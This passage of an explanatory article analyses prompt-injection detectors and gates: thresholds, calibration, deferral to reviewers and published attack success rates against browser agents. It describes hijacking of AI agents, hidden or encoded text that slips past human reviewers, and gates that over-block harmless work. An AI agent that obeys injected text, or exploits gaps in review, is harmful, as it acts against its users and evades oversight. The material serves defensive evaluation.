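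None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences achieved both high security (few injections executed) and high fidelity (few ignored). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest fidelity, ignoring only 3.5% of the injections, but it executed 52.2%. Further training eased this trade-off for the SecAlign model. The researchers trained it to prefer processing injections over ignoring them, and ignoring them over executing them. On editing tasks, which were absent from that training, the share processed rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while the share executed stayed below 1%.

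These defences change the model, and the study didn't test a gate, but a gate that deletes suspected injections would cause the same kind of loss. The fidelity score would also need changing for a gate that blocks whole texts, because it counts only ignored injections as failures. Refusals fall into a separate category, so a gate that refused every request would score 100% for both security and fidelity. Hermon and colleagues also use the share of cases processed without being executed, which would be 0% for such a gate.

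Under the rule that Hermon and colleagues derive, an application deletes a suspicious sentence when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(1 + k). This formula matches the blocking threshold given earlier, but k is now the harm from obeying an injection divided by the harm from losing a legitimate sentence. The threshold is 50% for a translation service where the two harms are equal, and about 0.1% for a payment agent where obeying an injection is 1,000 times as harmful.

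### When is a score good enough to show doubt?

A gate can also defer doubtful cases to a person or a stronger detector, but it then needs a score that shows which cases are doubtful. Calibration measures how well the score does this. For example, if a score is calibrated, 80% of the texts that score about 0.8 are attacks.

Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. It converts a score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides that by a number T and converts the result back. With T = 4, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.24 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Scaling doesn't change how the texts rank by score, so it can't improve recall at a given FPR.

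Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. On a test set that is half attacks, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the text is an attack. In traffic with 1,000 harmless inputs per attack, the odds for the same text are 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who knows roughly how common attacks are can make this correction if the attacks and harmless texts resemble those in the test set.

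Lan and colleagues tested calibration on the same 47,611 inputs, where no detector had caught more than one attack in eight at an FPR of 1%. Scaling lowered the expected calibration error of the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 0.821 to 0.571. The average score of the attacks it missed rose from 0.01 to 0.29, but all 39,119 still scored below the default threshold of 0.5. Jev, trained to give calibrated probabilities, had an error of 0.541, hardly better than the scaled Prompt Guard 2.

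A low calibration error wouldn't have proved much either. Attacks made up 88.2% of the inputs, so a program that scored every text 0.882 would have had zero calibration error without detecting anything.

### A gate with two thresholds

A gate that defers has two thresholds, like the first detector in a cascade, and sends texts that score between them to a reviewer. The following invented example has 100,000 harmless inputs and 100 attacks.

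| Score | Decision | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | Block | 60 | 100 |
| Between them | Defer | 30 | 1,900 |
| Below both | Allow | 10 | 98,000 |

If the reviewer misses 20% of the deferred attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of the deferred harmless texts, the review step catches 24 more attacks and adds 95 false alarms. The whole system then has a recall of 84% and an FPR of 0.195%. The high threshold alone would give 60% recall at a 0.1% FPR, and the low threshold alone would give 90% recall at a 2% FPR.

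Counting each deferral as a catch would give a recall of 90%, because it includes six attacks that the reviewer let through. If the developer also leaves deferred harmless texts out of the false alarms, the FPR appears to be 0.1%, about half its true value. In Yang's study, the choice of how to count deferrals changed GPT-5.5's miss rate sevenfold. A fair report gives the share of texts deferred and the errors that remain after review.

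The two thresholds should depend on the losses from a false alarm, a missed attack and a review. Let these be 1, k and c respectively. If a text has probability p of being an attack, the expected loss is pk from allowing it and 1 − p from blocking it. If the reviewer is always right, the loss from deferring it is c. The gate should therefore allow texts with p below c/k, block those with p above 1 − c, and defer the rest. With k = 100 and c = 0.1, it would defer texts with p between 0.1% and 90%.

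That range shrinks quickly when the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer misses a share m of attacks and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless texts, deferring costs

c + pmk + (1 − p)f.

If the reviewer has m = 0.2 and f = 0.05, as in the example, the gate should defer only texts whose probability of being an attack is between about 0.2% and 4%. Above 4%, the risk that the reviewer misses an attack outweighs the harm of blocking a harmless text. At these costs, deferral gives the invented gate a total cost of about 1,990, compared with 4,100 for the high threshold alone and 3,000 for the low one alone.

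### What deferral achieved in a test

Lan and colleagues also measured how many inputs a gate had to defer for the whole system to miss at most 1% of attacks. They tested three detectors and deferred the most uncertain inputs first. GPT-5.5 reviewed the deferred inputs, so the results don't measure how well human reviewers would do.

| Detector in the gate | Inputs deferred | Final FPR | Average time per input |
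|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 91.9% | 40.6% | 3.7 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 92.5% | 43.7% | 3.7 seconds |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% | 3.9 seconds |

On its own, the larger Prompt Guard 2 took 0.04 seconds. The differences between the three gates are too small to rank them.

The reviewer's threshold explains much of this result. The researchers set it at 0.053 to avoid misses. On the data used to set it, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless texts, and the published rates suggest that it also released very few texts in the main test. With the larger Prompt Guard 2, the system allowed about 3,770 inputs in total, slightly fewer than the 3,860 that the gate decided without review. The system may therefore have done little more than allow the lowest-scoring 8% and block the rest, while making a slow model call for each deferred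 input.

With such a reviewer, deferral would almost never be worthwhile. Only 1.4% of the harmless texts sent for review would be released, so a review would have to cost less than 1.4% of what a false alarm costs to be better than blocking the text. A higher threshold for the reviewer might balance false alarms and missed attacks much better, since GPT-5.5 ranked attacks better than any other detector in the test. The results show that one poorly balanced reviewer can make a system work badly, but they don't show how well deferral would work with a better one.

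The researchers also add up costs, counting a false alarm as 1, a missed attack as 100 and a review as 0.5. The three systems cost 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input would have cost only 0.12, because so few inputs in the test were harmless. With 1,000 harmless inputs per attack, allowing everything would cost about 0.10 per input, while the best system's false alarms would cost 0.41, before counting any reviews. The researchers call the assigned costs illustrative, and the test's unusual mix of inputs makes the totals a poor guide for any real product.

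### Reviewer load

Reviewers spend most of their time on harmless texts. In the invented example above, the gate defers 1,930 texts for every 100,100 inputs, which take 64 hours to read at two minutes each. Only one deferred text in 64 is an attack, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time but catch no attacks. Under time pressure, reviewers may start to do this. A developer can check for this by mixing known attacks into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

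A reviewer can also judge only what the review screen shows. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may receive text that the normal view of a page hides, or text in a language or encoding that the agent can interpret but the reviewer can't. Showing the full text solves the first problem but doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands it. Like a detector, the reviewer also needs the user's task and the source of the text.

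Deferral suits a mail scanner, which can hold a message for an hour, better than a chat assistant, which can't make a user wait that long. An agent can ask for review only before an action such as a payment. This would probably require fewer reviews than checking every doubtful text, because many flagged texts never lead to a harmful action, but none of these studies measured the reduction.

### What developers report about deployed safeguards

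Anthropic has published attack success rates for its Chrome extension with and without safeguards. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards therefore gave this model almost no extra protection. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts by an attacker who could try 100 times in each test environment.

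VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. With extended thinking on, 31.5% of attempts to hijack the browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. But according to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

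In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had cut the attack success rate without safeguards from 31.5% to 3.70%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the model an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. Even if no attack succeeded, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%.

As models resist more attacks by themselves, a gate prevents fewer hijacks but still stops as many harmless tasks. Suppose a gate stops 1% of harmless tasks, and there are 1,000 harmless tasks for each attempted attack. If the gate cuts attack success from 31.5% to 0.5%, it stops about 32 harmless tasks for each hijack it prevents. If the model alone already holds attack success to 3.7%, even a gate that catches every attack stops about 270 harmless tasks for each hijack it prevents.

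That 1% is an assumption, because the published attack success rates don't measure how often the safeguards interrupt harmless work. The rates also reflect all the safeguards together, so they can't be attributed to a detector alone. OpenAI's figures are even harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score for known attacks on one surface, the connectors that link the model to outside services. To judge how much a deployed gate helps, a developer would need measurements of attack success and completed harmless tasks with the gate on and off.
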